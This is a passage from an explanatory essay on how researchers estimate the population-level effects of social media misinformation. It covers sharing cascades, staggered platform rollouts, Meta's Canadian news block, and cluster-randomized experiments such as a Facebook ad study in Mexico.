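Critics of the sceptics also say that small effects can matter when they reach a whole population. CREST's *Psychological interventions to combat misinformation* makes this point about behaviour, and David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, grants in Penn CSSLab's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* that rare misinformation can have a large impact. The inoculation paper gives the example of the 2016 American election, where the margin in the decisive states was 0.09% of all votes cast. Almost anything could have tipped a result that close. Governments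 therefore have reason to care about effects that an individual reader could sensibly ignore, but a small effect on 200 million people doesn't make any one of them much worse at judging the news.

A better reason to doubt experiments on individuals is that they can miss effects that grow as people pass things on. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* notes that simulations support the idea that a modest fall in individual sharing can cause a much larger fall in the total. Suppose 100 people see a rumour and each person who sees it passes it to 0.9 new people on average. It eventually reaches 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000 people. If that average falls to 0.8, the rumour reaches only 500. An experimenter who tested the change on a few scattered users would find that they shared 11% less, but could miss that the same change across the platform would halve the rumour's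 reach.

### Experiments on places instead of people

To detect a shared effect, researchers need to compare whole groups whose supply of information differs. Williams notes that nobody can run an experiment that removes social media from an entire society for years, but there are partial substitutes.

Platforms and networks often reach some places before others. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used the staggered dates to show that its arrival made students' mental health worse. Their estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined. Researchers could have tested knowledge of current affairs in the same way if the surveys had covered it. But a comparison between colleges would miss any change in national newspapers, because students at every college could read the same ones.

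Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied how the spread of fast mobile internet across 116 countries affected approval of governments. Approval fell when 3G arrived, but only where the internet was uncensored. After the Panama Papers and other revelations, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their governments as corrupt, so some of the lost trust came from learning accurate information. Mobile internet brought news sites and search engines as well as social media feeds, so the study can't isolate the effect of social media.

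Blocking news on social media across a whole country offers another test. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, after Parliament passed a law to make large platforms pay publishers. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, reported that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. The drop shows that the block worked, but not whether Canadians came to know less or whether newspapers changed their reporting once they had no reason to write for Facebook.

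A researcher could check samples of newspaper stories from before and after the block for errors. If the error rate in Canadian papers fell from 6% to 5% while the rate in similar American papers rose from 6% to 7%, the researcher would estimate that the block lowered the Canadian rate by two percentage points. This assumes that the Canadian rate would otherwise have risen as the American one did. Because the block affected only one country, an election or a round of layoffs in Canadian newsrooms could produce the same figures. The block also took news away from people who had relied on Facebook for it, so fewer Canadians might read newspapers even if the papers became more accurate.

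Randomly assigning whole communities would deal with most of these problems. Suppose researchers could control what share of each town used a ranked feed, and local papers responded as the publishers did in the first example.

| Share of the town using the feed | Errors in stories users read | Errors in stories non-users read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | No users | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

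Within each town, users and non-users face the same error rate. Only a comparison between towns reveals the harm.

José Ramón Enríquez and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Mexico before the 2018 elections, using Facebook ads about irregularities in municipal spending. The ads targeted 20% of the electorate in some municipalities, 80% in others, and nobody in the rest. Incumbent parties with clean or nearly clean records gained six to seven percentage points in targeted precincts. Untargeted precincts also shifted more in municipalities where the ads targeted 80% of the electorate, so comparing neighbours would have understated the effect. The experiment used accurate ads and measured votes, but researchers could use the same design to test how well people tell true claims from false ones.

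Such experiments need many towns because people in the same town resemble one another. If a fraction *r* of the variation in people's scores lies between towns and researchers survey *m* people in each town, dividing the total number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* gives the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. With 1,000 people in each of 100 towns and an *r* of 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so 100,000 participants give the same precision as a simple random sample of about 9,100. Meta recruited more people than that for its 2020 experiments, but it would have to change the feed for entire towns. *Misinformed about misinformation* notes that platforms have been reluctant even to share data with independent researchers.
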